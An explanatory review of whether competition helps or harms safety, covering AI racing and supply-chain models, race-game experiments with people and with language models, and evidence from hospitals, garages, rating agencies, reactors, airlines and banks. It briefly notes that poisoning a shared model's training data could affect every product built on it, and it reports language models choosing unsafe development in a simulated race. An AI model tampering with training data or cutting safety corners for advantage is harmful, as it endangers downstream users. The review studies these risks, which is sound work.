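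In the model, a minimum standard for adapters alone benefits the creator, which earns more while doing less. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) reports that Google, Microsoft and others pressed the EU to regulate the companies that adapt general-purpose models rather than those that create them. The EU's final AI Act also imposes duties on creators, and the American state laws on frontier models apply to creators, so neither is the kind of rule that backfires in the model.

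### Whether adapters would make up the difference

Tsoy finds that weak safety rules do not backfire in his model. A minimum safety standard for the businesses that use the AI model either has no effect or raises safety, and a minimum for the provider never lowers it. Very strict rules are the danger, because they may lead businesses to stop using the model or the provider to leave the market. Tsoy attributes the difference between his results and those of Laufer and colleagues to their simpler treatment of safety costs, competition and bargaining.

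The formulas suggest a more specific reason, which is that the adapter in Laufer and colleagues' game adds a fixed amount of safety, while each business in Tsoy's aims for a fixed total and fills whatever gap the provider leaves. If that total is 0.5, a business adds 0.25 when the provider has done 0.25, and 0.5 when the provider has done nothing. A floor of 0.49 then changes nobody's behaviour, because the product would have reached 0.5 anyway.

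The two patterns come from different assumptions about costs and benefits. Tsoy assumes that each additional training example costs the same but helps less than the one before, so a business stops when the data reaches a certain total. Laufer and colleagues assume that each additional step helps as much as the last but costs the adapter more, so the adapter stops after a certain amount of work. Tsoy's version seems plausible for a travel agency that can keep collecting examples of wrong refund advice, but less so for a weakness deep in the original model, such as a tendency to help with cyberattacks. A small business may be unable to fix that at any reasonable price. Rules that apply only to adapters are therefore riskiest where adapters depend most on the creator.

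### The safety risks of concentration

Vipra and Korinek describe several ways in which market concentration creates dangers. They also accept part of the argument that a market with one or two developers may be safer if rivalry makes developers careless, and they add that a government can watch a few companies more easily than many.

Products built on the same model share a point of failure. If a single model runs customer service, advertising and manufacturing across the economy, every product built on it inherits its errors, and users may discover them only once the model is in wide use. Someone who tampers with the model's training data can affect all those products at once. The provider can also cut off businesses that have no other supplier.

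Suppose each model has a 5% chance of a serious flaw. If everyone uses one model, the whole economy has a 5% chance of being affected. With ten models of equal size and unrelated flaws, the expected share of the economy affected is still 5%, but the chance that all ten fail together is practically zero. Ten models are safer if society can cope with scattered failures but not with a general one. The advantage shrinks if developers build their models in similar ways, because the models may then share flaws.

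Another danger is regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control. A few very profitable developers would have the money and the motive to weaken safety rules. This is a serious problem for limiting competition to improve safety, because customers of a dominant developer have few alternatives and so depend more on those rules. Vipra and Korinek add that monopoly profits could pay for more powerful models sooner, which would undo some of the delay that weaker competition was meant to bring.

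They recommend both that competition authorities keep the market open to challengers and that regulators hold the leading developers to strict standards, much as they do with public utilities. They recommend this because they expect the market for the most capable models to tend towards natural monopoly, where one company can serve the market more cheaply than several.

So far the market has not gone that way. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the AI supply chain, measures concentration on an index that reaches 10,000 for a monopoly. The use of AI models scores about 1,150, roughly equivalent to nine companies of equal size. Memory chips score 4,174, and the machines that print advanced chips are at or near the maximum. The score for models covers models in general, and Vipra and Korinek expected strong competition among all but the most capable. Still, the figures suggest that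 the tightest bottlenecks are in hardware, where a failure would interrupt the supply of AI rather than spread the same error through every product.

### Subsidising the more careful developer

A government could help a careful developer win instead of choosing how many developers there should be. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study this using the price of computing power. In their model, each developer buys computing power and divides it between safety and performance, which improves its chance of winning a race. Better performance may also make a system harder to keep safe. Jensen and colleagues could not solve the model with algebra, so they computed the equilibrium for many combinations of assumptions. Their results are patterns in those calculations, not proofs.

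Cheaper computing power for everyone can raise or lower safety. Suppose that performance and safety both grow with the square root of the computing power used for them, and that each 1% of extra performance cuts a developer's odds of avoiding disaster by 1.5%. If developers double the computing power they use for both, the odds fall by 16%, for example from 4:1 to about 3.4:1. If each 1% of extra performance cuts the odds by only 0.5%, the same doubling raises them by 19%.

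Jensen and colleagues call a developer safety-conscious if it believes that safety is hard to achieve. When the government can choose which developer to subsidise, and one is much more safety-conscious than its rival, subsidising that developer is usually better than subsidising the rival. But if it is only somewhat more safety-conscious, subsidising it often makes a disaster more likely.

They explain how this can happen in a related case, where the careful developer expects to lose more from a disaster than its rival does. A subsidy makes the careful developer a stronger competitor, and the less careful one cuts corners to keep up. The careful developer may be unable to offset this with its own safety work. Subsidising the less careful developer can work better. A company with a comfortable lead can afford to spend more on safety, and its careful rival will not cut its own safety work much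 in response.

A large enough subsidy to either developer makes a disaster very unlikely, because the other can no longer compete and the winner can spend freely on safety. But this creates the kind of dominant company that worries Vipra and Korinek. The result also depends on the subsidized developer caring only about winning. If it wants better performance for its own sake, it may use the cheap computing power to improve performance instead of safety.

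Helping companies can also have unwanted effects in later models. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, giving every company more resources increases the danger in a crowded market. In Gan's model, developers race faster when safety research becomes more productive, because the risk is lower, and this cancels 26% to 34% of the improvement. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) finds that subsidised computing power benefits consumers, since the provider charges less for adapting its model and businesses use the savings to improve their products. A subsidy that benefits consumers could still make a race more dangerous.

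### Who pays for the harm, and whether buyers can see it

The travel agencies invested in safety because accidents cost them money. In the example with two agencies, better training removed 0.1 of unit cost, all of it from accidents. If the accidents instead hurt outsiders who can recover only half their losses, each agency's unit cost is 0.35 before the training and 0.3 after it. The first to invest gains 0.015 instead of 0.028, so neither will spend 0.025 on training. If the outsiders recover nothing, the training is worth nothing to the agencies, no matter how strongly they compete.

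Buyers can discourage risk as much as a court can. If accidents hurt an agency's own customers, and those customers can tell which chatbot is risky, they will pay less for it. In this model, a 0.1 fall in what customers are willing to pay reduces profit by exactly as much as a 0.1 rise in unit cost. This works only if the victims are also the buyers. People whose likeness appears in fake intimate images, an example from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, usually are not the buyers.

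Which company in the supply chain is liable may matter less than how much of the harm the companies must pay for in total. In an extension of Tsoy's model, where the provider and the businesses also bargain over safety work, dividing the existing liability between them changes only the fees, because the provider passes its share on. Making them pay for harm that outsiders now bear usually increases safety, unless training cannot prevent most of the accidents.

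Even if companies had to pay in full for the harm they cause, they may still race to take customers from each other, as in the model by Choi and colleagues. The travel agencies also want each other's customers, which is why they invest more than they would collectively prefer. Competition for customers therefore improves safety when customers choose the safer product and reduces it when they choose the one that arrives first. Jensen and colleagues argue that few people will buy a self-driving car that drives well but is not safe, so its maker gives up little by investing in safety. A frontier developer may face both kinds of pressure over a single release. Its business customers will soon notice if the model gives more wrong answers than a rival's, but they are unlikely to notice that the developer cut short its tests of whether the model helps with cyberattacks.

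## Laboratory experiments on racing

The racing models assume that each company works out which choice benefits it most and then makes it. Experimenters can test whether people behave this way by paying them to play similar games, although a player with a few pounds at stake may not behave as an AI company would.

### A race between two players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online and paired them as rival technology companies. In each round, both players chose between Safe and Unsafe development without knowing the other's choice. Safe moved a company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also earned 1.4 points more in that round, whatever the rival did. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, for an average length of nine rounds. The company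 in front at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and companies that tied shared the prize.

Choosing Unsafe risked a setback, in which the winner of the race lost everything they had earned in it. A winner who had always chosen Unsafe faced the maximum risk, which was 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. A winner who had chosen it half the time faced half the maximum, and losers faced no risk. The table gives the expected earnings, in points, of a player who makes the same choice in every round.

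| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Safe against an Unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

In the 10% group, Unsafe is the better choice whatever the rival does. In the 60% and 90% groups, a player does best to match a rival who always makes the same choice, much as two companies in the release game by Choi and colleagues may both wait or both rush. But players could also mix Safe and Unsafe choices. Against a rival who always chooses Safe, one Unsafe choice in a nine-round race is enough to win by half a step, and even in the 90% group it carries only a 10% risk of a setback.

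### The predictions that failed

Before collecting any data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions. They expected people to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected players' attitudes to risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to affect how often players chose Unsafe. Neither prediction held. In the main sample of 338 people, players chose Unsafe 56% of the time at both levels of risk, and their choice of gamble did not predict how often they did so.

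The result also fits the game theory poorly. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the model that accompanies the experiment, in which strategies that earn more become more common. At its main settings, the model predicts 98% Unsafe play when the maximum risk is 60% and only 2% when it is 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han got closer to the observed figures by assuming that earnings had very little influence on which strategies spread.

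The researchers added the 10% group later, after early players behaved differently from what their original model predicted. People in that group chose Unsafe 64% of the time, significantly more than in the other two groups. But 69% of them were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% group. The difference is no longer statistically significant in a regression that adjusts for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, and allows for the link between paired players.

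### Copying and falling behind

The paper's title comes from results found by exploring the data afterwards. The clearest pattern was that people copied their rivals. In the fullest version of the analysis, when a player had just chosen Safe, a rival's Unsafe choice in the previous round multiplied the player's odds of choosing Unsafe by 1.8 (coefficient 0.607, p = 0.002), which would raise a 50% chance to 65%.

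The statistical model that Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered gives a much smaller coefficient of 0.28 (p = 0.057), which would raise a 50% chance to 57%. Because this model allows each pair its own general level of Unsafe play, it removes any lasting similarity between partners, including similarity that early copying produced. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but its direction is the same in every version of the analysis. The effect also implies that a Safe choice makes a rival more likely to choose Safe, so one company's restraint might spread as well as its carelessness.

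The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter (coefficient −0.296, p = 0.048). If the analysis leaves out what players did in the first round, the coefficient is −0.238 and not statistically significant (p = 0.113). For players who had just chosen Unsafe, the combined coefficients associate a bigger lead with slightly more Unsafe play. A simpler model with a single lead coefficient for all situations also gives a small positive value that is not significant.

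Even a strong effect would be hard to apply to AI. In the experiment, only winners could suffer a setback, so a player with no hope of catching up could choose Unsafe without risk and collect the extra 1.4 points a round. But an AI developer that is losing the race can still cause a disaster.

Fernández Domingos and Han also warn that these are associations. A player's choice depends on everything that has happened in the race, so the coefficients do not isolate the effect of one round on the next. They also explain little of what people did. When Pham and colleagues predicted players' choices from the previous round, the gap between the companies, the level of risk and the round number, their predictions scored 0.62 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

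The experiment cannot show whether competition makes people less careful, because the amount of competition never changed. Everyone had one rival and raced for the same prize. The experiment also leaves out the harm to outsiders that makes racing a problem for society, since players gambled only with their own winnings. People might take more or less care when strangers could get hurt, but the game did not test this.

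### Contests with more rivals

Some older experiments vary the number of rivals, but their players gambled for prizes rather than developing a technology. Eriksen and Kvaløy (2015), in *No guts, no glory*, gave students at a Norwegian university 100 tokens in each round to bet in a lottery. A bet had a 20% chance of paying back four times the stake and was otherwise lost. Whoever had the most tokens at the end of the round won a cash prize. The best strategy was to bet nothing, since a student who kept all 100 tokens could lose only to someone who won the lottery, or in a tie-break with others who had also bet nothing.

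Students bet an average of 17.8 tokens against one rival and 36.7 against three. When groups of four also learned how many tokens the last winner had finished with, the average rose to 50.5, and a high winning total led the others to bet more in the next round. News of a rival's successful gamble might have a similar effect in a market.

Part of the increase from 17.8 to 36.7 may have occurred because betting cost students less in the larger groups. Suppose the other students bet nothing. A student who also bets nothing wins half the time in a pair and a quarter of the time in a group of four, whereas a student who bets wins 20% of the time in either. Eriksen and Kvaløy set the prize at 50 kroner for pairs and 100 for groups of four, so betting cost an average of 15 kroner in a pair and only 5 in a group of four. Something similar can happen in a race between companies, where a careful company's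 chance of winning shrinks as rivals join, while a successful gamble may still win the whole prize.

The leader's share of the prize also matters. *The effect of competition on risk taking in contests* (Spadoni and Potters, 2018) compared contests between two players with contests among eight. Each player chose how many of 100 boxes to open. One box held a red chip and the others held green chips. Green chips helped the player win a prize, but finding the red chip destroyed all of them, so opening 40 boxes meant a 40% risk of losing them.

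In one version of the contest, each player's chance of winning the prize was proportional to their green chips, and players opened an average of about 36 boxes with one rival and 35 with seven, a difference well within chance. In the other version, the player with the most chips won the prize, and the average rose from 38 boxes with one rival to 51 with seven. More rivals increased risk-taking only when a small lead was enough to win the whole prize, which fits the role of first-mover advantage in the racing models.

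The equilibrium that Spadoni and Potters calculated also suggests that an additional rival increases risk most when there are few players. When the best performer takes everything, the predicted risk rises from 45% with two players to 51% with three, but only from about 55% with four to 57% with five. If AI developers followed this pattern, a merger that reduced their number from five to four would hardly change how much risk they took. However, the experiment tested only groups of two and eight.

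Research on contests gives mixed support to the idea that people take more risks when they are behind. *Evidence gathering under competitive and noncompetitive rewards* (2024) reviews several studies. In an experiment by Vandegrift and Brown, less able players were more likely to choose risky strategies. Nieken and Sliwka found a more complicated pattern when the outcomes of the players' gambles were correlated. If two gambles succeed or fail together, a leader can protect its position by gambling whenever its rival does. Choi and colleagues expect the risks of different AI systems to be highly correlated, so the leading developer might take as many risks as those behind it. In a study of mutual funds, Taylor found that managers who were ahead took more risk than those who were behind.

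In both the AI race game and the contests with more rivals, a failed gamble hurt only the player who took it. Research on unethical behaviour is more relevant to harm to others. *Psychological constraint on unethical behavior in team-based competition* cites an experiment in which such behaviour was most likely at a medium intensity of competition, for reasons that remain unclear. If AI developers behaved the same way, the effect of another rival would depend on how intense the competition already was.

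### Language models as players

Pham and colleagues repeated the AI race with language models in place of people. Fernández Domingos and Han were among the researchers, so this is not an independent check of their results. The seven models compared with people behaved very differently from one another, though they all played under the same rules and for the same points. In the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano and between 73% and 83% for the three Gemini models. People chose Unsafe 56% of the time.

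The models also responded differently to risk. As the maximum risk rose from 10% to 90%, Gemini 3 Flash went from always choosing Unsafe to choosing it 54% of the time, while GPT-5-nano chose it only 12% to 15% of the time throughout. The wording of the prompt could matter more than the choice of model. Pham and colleagues sometimes added a description of the company's executive, whose willingness to take risks was set at one of six levels. Moving from the lowest level to the highest raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points.

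Extended versions of the game had three, four or five companies, all run by the same model. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16% of the time with three companies, 27% with four and 22% with five. GPT-5.4-nano chose it 84%, 87% and 84% of the time. Neither model chose Unsafe steadily more or less often as the number of companies increased.

GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe only 50% to 58% of the time in two-company races, less often than in three-company races. But Pham and colleagues did not run the two sets of races under matched conditions, and adding companies also changed the payoffs. When everyone chooses Safe, each company gains 1 point per round if there are two companies but loses 0.2 points if there are five. The extra Unsafe play could come from the less generous payoffs or the longer prompt instead of the extra rival.

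It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this in detail only for Qwen2.5-7B, a small model outside the group of seven. It correctly answered 97% of questions about the rules, but only 22% of those about how a round would change the race and 17% of those about expected earnings. Giving it the arithmetic for the current round raised its Unsafe play from 52% to 61%, although the game had not changed. The other models may understand the race better, but sensible-looking choices don't prove that they do.

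### Adding a regulator

In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) had language models play a regulator, a developer and a user. If the user adopts the product, a developer that follows the rules gets a payoff of 3.5. One that breaks them gets 4 under a lenient regulator and 2.5 under a strict one, so the developer does better by complying only if the regulator is strict. In some games the user also knew the regulator's reputation and could use it to decide whether to adopt the product.

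The effect of that information depended on the model playing. When the three players met only once, it made users played by GPT-4o more trusting and developers more compliant. With Mistral Large, users mostly refused the product and developers broke the rules. Over ten rounds without that information, GPT-4o's developers and regulators became less cooperative. Mistral Large's also became less cooperative at first, but then recovered.

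Each game has only one developer, so it cannot show whether safety rules do more good when developers compete. An experiment on that question would have to vary both the number of developers and the strictness of the rules. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) describes a simulation that comes closer to this design. Language models play several competing AI companies, their funders and a regulator, and the companies decide how much to spend on safety. But the prompts describe one company as a laboratory built around safety research and another as a small start-up with limited computing power. If the first company spends more on safety, its description in the prompt may be the reason.

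All of these simulations are weak evidence about real companies, because a model's choices can change with a sentence in the prompt, whereas a company's depend on investors, customers, lawyers and staff who may disagree. Simulations can help researchers find faults in a game before they pay people to play it. They are more direct evidence where organisations let AI agents make the decisions. Buscemi and colleagues had one such use in mind, in which developers use agents to help draft guidelines for governing AI.

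## What happened to safety when other industries became more competitive

Real organisations have more at stake than players in a laboratory, and governments have sometimes changed how much competition organisations face. Economists call such a change a natural experiment if it affects some organisations more than others for reasons unrelated to their safety. They can compare how safety changed in the two groups. In an invented example, a reform makes hospitals compete for patients, and death rates fall from 10% to 8% at hospitals with no rivals nearby and from 10% to 7% at hospitals with several. If both groups would otherwise have improved equally, competition saved one patient in every hundred at the hospitals with rivals. The method fails if something else changed at the same time in only one group.

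English hospitals are the most useful case because the government introduced competition among them twice, under different rules, and researchers judged the results by heart-attack deaths both times.

### English hospitals when prices were negotiable

The National Health Service (NHS) treats patients free of charge, mostly in public hospitals. In 1991 the government split the bodies that pay for hospital care from the hospitals that provide it, and made the hospitals compete for contracts. Propper (2018), in *Competition in health care*, reviews this reform and the later one. The contracts of the 1990s dealt with price and the number of treatments, and waiting time was generally the only aspect of quality they covered. Buyers could not easily have asked for more. Hospitals' death rates were not public in any form until 1999, according to Propper, Burgess and Green (2000), in *Does Competition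 between Hospitals Improve the Quality of Care?*

*Competition and Quality* (Propper, Burgess and Gossage, 2008) compared hospitals that had many rivals with hospitals that had few. The 2003 working-paper version measured competition by the hospitals within 30 minutes' drive. It also used changes in government policy. Ministers promoted competition until 1995, played it down in 1996 and 1997, and then discouraged it, so any effect of competition should have weakened in the later years.

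Competition between English hospitals in the 1990s made heart-attack care worse. While the government allowed hospitals to compete, heart-attack death rates fell more slowly in areas with more rival hospitals, although waiting times became shorter. Propper and colleagues conclude that hospitals cut quality where buyers could not see it in order to shorten waiting times, which buyers could see.

The study's main weakness is that it relies on one measure of quality, the death rate from heart attacks. This figure is harder to manipulate than most hospital statistics, but treating heart attacks is only a small part of what a hospital does, and the rate fluctuates from year to year in hospitals with few patients. The researchers also could not observe what managers cut.

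### English hospitals when prices were fixed

The government reintroduced competition in the mid-2000s. From January 2006, patients who needed planned treatment had the right to choose from at least four hospitals, and from 2008 they could choose any qualified one. The government now set the price of most planned treatments, so a hospital could not win patients by charging less.

Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper (2013), in *Death by Market Power*, compared death rates in 2003 and 2007. They expected the reform to matter most where several hospitals were close together, and measured this with an index of market concentration. A good hospital attracts patients from its neighbours, which makes its market look more concentrated. To avoid this problem, they based the index on patients' predicted choices of hospital instead of their actual choices.

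In hospitals, competition appeared to save lives. The heart-attack death rate fell by about 3% more at a hospital whose market was 10% less concentrated (elasticity 0.291, standard error 0.115). The average death rate was 6.9%, so the difference is about 0.2 percentage points. *When hospitals compete, do patients win?* (American Economic Association, 2016) reports a 2.3-point gap in survival between the hospitals with the most competition and those with the least. Hospitals that faced more competition did not spend detectably more than the others.

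Two results in the paper's appendix make the finding less certain. If the index is based on the hospitals patients actually went to, the estimated effect on heart-attack deaths is similar (0.258) but no longer statistically significant. Some of the gap also opened before patients had a choice. Gaynor and colleagues found that the death rate at the quarter of hospitals with the least competition had worsened since 2003, relative to the others, by about 7% in 2004, 10% in 2005, 14% in 2006 and 24% in 2007. The differences for 2004 and 2005 could be due to chance, but the two groups may already have been diverging.

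### A second look at the heart-attack result

Moscelli, Gravelle and colleagues (2018), in *Heterogeneous effects of patient choice and hospital competition on mortality*, repeated the test with the records of 288,279 heart-attack patients from 2002 to 2010. They made two changes that affected the result. They adjusted for the type of heart attack, because the risk of dying ranges from 3.2% to 9.8% depending on the type. They also allowed the effect of a patient's age, illnesses and other characteristics to differ before and after 2006, because medicine was improving faster for some patients than for others and the new payment system may have changed how hospitals recorded diagnoses.

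With both changes, the effect on heart-attack deaths nearly disappears. The reform reduced them by an estimated 0.18 percentage points on average, with a 95% confidence interval from a reduction of 0.91 to an increase of 0.56. The estimate for strokes is similarly small and uncertain. Deaths after hip fractures fell by 0.62 points from an average of 3.5%, though the interval barely excludes zero.

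Moscelli and colleagues have more detailed data, so their result deserves more weight. It suggests that competition after 2006 helped some patients and made little difference to most. They also cite evidence that competition slightly increased emergency readmissions after planned hip and knee replacements. There is therefore still a contrast with the 1990s, but a weaker one. Competition slowed the fall in heart-attack deaths under the first reform and did no measurable harm to heart-attack patients under the second.

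### What else changed between the two reforms

Economists usually explain the contrast by how prices were set. Hospitals that cannot compete on price have to attract patients in other ways, such as by offering better care. If they can compete on price, and buyers notice price more than quality, they gain by spending less on care. Propper finds that most theoretical models predict this pattern and that American evidence broadly supports it. In the US, competition improves care where the government fixes prices, as it does for older patients in its Medicare programme, but its effects are less clear where hospitals and insurers negotiate prices.

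But the English government changed much more than prices. In the 1990s, officials and some family doctors bought care for patients, whereas after 2006 patients chose for themselves with a doctor's advice. They could look up information about hospitals on a public website. Well-run hospitals gained more freedom and could keep their surpluses, and private clinics entered the market. Propper writes that researchers cannot yet say how much each change contributed.

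By 2006 England also had a national regulator of hospital quality, which began work after the first reform had ended. Propper reports in *Healthcare competition saves lives* that hospitals the regulator rated highly before the second reform attracted more patients afterwards. So the regulator may have helped competition work by telling patients and their doctors where care was good, as well as by putting pressure on bad hospitals directly. That would make competition and safety regulation complements, but the English evidence cannot separate the regulator's effect from that of fixed prices. Fixed prices remove one of the rewards for substandard care, but they are not a safety rule because they don't require any hospital to meet a standard.

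Hospital mergers are a useful check because they reduce competition. England's government merged many hospitals between 1997 and 2005, cutting the median number in a local market from seven to five. Propper reports that the mergers did not improve clinical results. *Labor and Product Market Power, Endogenous Quality* examines nearly 150 mergers between American hospitals in concentrated local markets from 1996 to 2022, and finds that they worsened care and raised patients' death rates. Private insurers negotiate prices with hospitals in the US, so negotiable prices alone do not make competition dangerous. In both countries, the case for merging hospitals to protect patients looks weak.

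Hospitals compete for patients who can choose where to go, such as people who need a new hip. Heart-attack patients arrive in an emergency and don't compare hospitals, so competition could help them only indirectly, for example by making the whole hospital better managed. Propper cites evidence that English hospitals with more rivals do have better management. But hospitals that treat one condition well are often mediocre at another, and the different measures of quality are only weakly related. Competition for some customers is therefore an unreliable way to protect others who can't choose.

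### Garages and rating agencies

Competition can also lead businesses to please their customers in ways that harm other people. Many governments require emissions tests for cars and license private garages to carry them out. A garage that illegally passes a car that should fail pleases the driver, but the car's pollution harms others. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Bennett, Pierce and colleagues studied 28 million of these tests at more than 11,000 facilities. They found that facilities with more competitors passed cars at higher rates and were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed.

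Some of the difference in pass rates could come from differences between the cars in busy and quiet areas, since garages are not located at random. The lost customers are stronger evidence because they explain why a garage with many rivals nearby would want to be lenient.

Bennett and colleagues expect this kind of misconduct especially where garages cannot compete freely on price. The mechanism is the same as in English hospitals, though the lesson seems to be the opposite. When a rule stops sellers from competing on price, they compete harder on whatever else customers want. Hospitals improve their care because patients want to survive, while garages issue more certificates because that is what drivers want.

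A company that issues bonds usually pays a credit rating agency to judge how likely it is to repay them, which tempts the agency to give a favourable rating. Moody's and S&P dominated this business until a third agency, Fitch, became a serious competitor. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, found that ratings from Moody's and S&P rose as Fitch grew. Those ratings also became worse at predicting defaults and matched bond yields, which reflect investors' own view of the risk, less closely.

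However, Fitch may have grown most in industries where ratings were rising for other reasons. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) corrected for unmeasured differences between industries and found no relation between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings. The case that competition inflated company ratings is therefore much weaker than it first appeared, although ratings that predict defaults badly are a problem even if they aren't too high on average.

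Evidence from ratings of government debt is also mixed. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, which covers 2000 to 2016, finds that S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, but lower ratings after a fourth agency, DBRS, gained share. DBRS itself seems to have been fairly lenient to win business. The study also finds that increased regulatory pressure weakened any tendency to inflate ratings to gain share. If so, regulation reduced the damage that competition could do, as one would expect if competition policy and regulation are complements.

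### Scientists who race to publish

*Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) describes competition among structural biologists, in which nobody pays for a particular result. These scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a public database, the Protein Data Bank. Several teams may work on the same protein, and the first to publish gets most of the credit. The database records objective measures of each structure's quality, so Hill and Stein could compare the quality of popular and unpopular projects.

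Proteins that looked more promising in advance attracted more competing teams, which finished the proteins' structures faster but at lower quality. Promising proteins might also be harder to work on, which would lower quality even without competition. Hill and Stein therefore looked separately at scientists whose jobs made them care less about publishing first. These scientists would have found difficult proteins just as difficult, but the pattern was weaker among them. This suggests that the race to publish caused at least part of the drop in quality.

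Hill and Stein estimate that improving the low-quality structures has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since the database opened in 1971. The range is wide, but the direction of the effect matches the racing models of AI. Of the industries covered here, this one most closely resembles the first-mover advantage in those models, because the reward depends on finishing first. Being able to measure quality didn't remove that advantage, since the team that published a structure first still got the credit even though other scientists could look up how good it was.

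A poor structure usually does much less harm than a dangerous product, and other scientists can redo it, so haste is more tolerable than it would be for a system that could cause a catastrophe.

### Nuclear reactors and airlines

Some dangerous industries became more competitive without becoming visibly less safe. When states restructured their electricity markets, utilities with state-controlled prices sold about half of the commercial nuclear reactors in the US to independent companies, which had to earn their money in the market. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to increase profits. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared the sold reactors with the others on several safety measures and found that safety improved after the sales, even though the reactors generated more electricity.

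An earlier version, Hausman (2011), sets out the argument optimists made at the time. A reactor with a safety problem may have to shut down, and a shutdown loses more money for an independent owner, who earns nothing from an idle reactor, than for a utility with guaranteed prices. Many precautions against accidents also prevent expensive shutdowns, so the new owners had a financial reason to take them. They also could not undercut one another by ignoring safety rules, because the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission supervised every reactor both before and after the sales.

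Hausman's result does not isolate the effect of competition, because the sales gave reactors new owners as well as new prices, and the new owners were often companies with more experience that already ran other reactors. The result also provides little evidence about the worst accidents, because none happened at an American reactor in the period and researchers can only count smaller failures. The incentive to operate safely may also fade if reactors stop making money, since the owner of a plant that is about to close anyway loses little from a shutdown. Hausman noted that the American fleet was ageing and that some plants might face longer-run problems with profitability.

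Congress ended federal control of airline fares and routes in 1978. New airlines entered the market and fares fell. The Federal Aviation Administration continued to regulate safety, so new airlines still had to meet federal standards for aircraft, maintenance and pilots. Accident rates continued their long decline in the following years.

That record rules out a collapse in safety, but competition could still have done some smaller harm. Aircraft and air traffic control were improving anyway, and accident rates might have fallen faster without the new competition. Every American airline was deregulated at about the same time, so there is no good comparison group. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) found that less profitable airlines tended to have more accidents, especially if they were small, which is some evidence that financial pressure affects safety. If competition drives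 profits very low, regulators may have to inspect the financially weakest companies more often.

### The argument about banks

Economists have debated for decades whether competition makes banks take too much risk. Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, argued that it does. A bank with little competition has a reason to be careful, because it expects large future profits that it would lose if it failed. Keeley found that American banks with more market power held more capital to absorb losses and paid less to borrow from investors who would lose money if the bank failed. He concluded that growing competition had helped cause the wave of bank failures in the 1980s.

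Competition can encourage banks to take risks by reducing the future profits they would lose if they failed. Suppose a risky loan would earn a bank an extra $5 million but has a 10% chance of ruining it. If the bank's future profits are worth $100 million, the expected loss is $10 million, so the bank doesn't make the loan. Once competition reduces those profits to $30 million, the expected loss is only $3 million, and the bank makes the loan. Deposit insurance makes the problem worse because insured customers have no reason to move their money to a safer bank.

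*The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited* (Boyd and De Nicoló, 2005) describes an effect in the other direction. Banks with little competition charge more for loans. Their borrowers then have to take bigger risks to pay the interest, and more of them default. A later model by Martinez-Miera and Repullo (2010) includes both effects. In that model, a bank's risk of failure can first fall and then rise as the number of banks increases, because additional competitors eventually leave each bank with too little income from good loans to cover its losses on bad ones.

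Empirical studies have not settled how competition affects risk in banking. Their results vary with the country and with how they measure competition and risk. But banking does give a reason to be cautious about the claim that an established company with few rivals will race less. Such a company may be careful because it has a valuable business to protect, but only if it would lose that business after an accident. A bank that the government considers too important to fail has less to lose, and the same might be true of a dominant AI developer.

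### Why competition helped in some industries and hurt in others

The table compares the industries by what wins business and by what stops a careless company from gaining an advantage.

| Industry | What wins business | Outside limits on rivals | Safety or quality with more competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| English hospitals, 1990s | Low prices, short waits | No national quality regulator | Heart-attack deaths fell more slowly |
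| English hospitals after 2006 | Short waits and good care | Fixed prices, quality regulator | Fewer hip-fracture deaths, little clear effect on others |
| Emissions testing | A passed test | Rules that the garages themselves apply | More lenient tests |
| Credit ratings | A high rating | Stricter regulation in later years | Disputed |
| Protein structures | Finishing first | No common minimum before publication | Lower quality |
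| US nuclear reactors | Cheap electricity | Federal regulator | Better |
| US airlines | Low fares, reliable service | Federal regulator | No visible decline |
| Banks | Good interest rates | Regulators of varying strictness | Disputed |

Customers protect safety only if they want it and can judge it. The hospital buyers of the 1990s presumably wanted their patients to survive heart attacks, but they could not see which hospitals were good at preventing deaths. Better information would probably have helped them. Drivers can already find lenient garages easily, and better information would probably have made that problem worse. A government that wants to rely on informed customers should therefore ask whether they would use the information to choose the safer product.

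Nuclear power shows that companies can have a reason to operate safely even when customers can't reward them for it. Electricity users don't know which reactor supplied their power. Reactor owners had reason to be careful because they feared a shutdown and the regulator could impose one. Both pressures applied to every independent owner, so none could gain much by neglecting safety.

An inspector has to be independent of the companies it inspects. Emissions testing failed because garages had to enforce the rules on drivers who were also their customers. The rules formally bound every garage, but garages enforced them less well when they faced more competition.

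None of these studies varied competition and safety regulation separately in the same industry, as a proper test of whether they complement each other would require. The work on government ratings comes closest, because it examined the effect of market share under different degrees of regulatory pressure. The rest of the evidence comes from comparing industries that differ in many ways. This evidence fits the view that competition is safer under strong rules, but eight cases, each with several possible explanations, cannot establish it.

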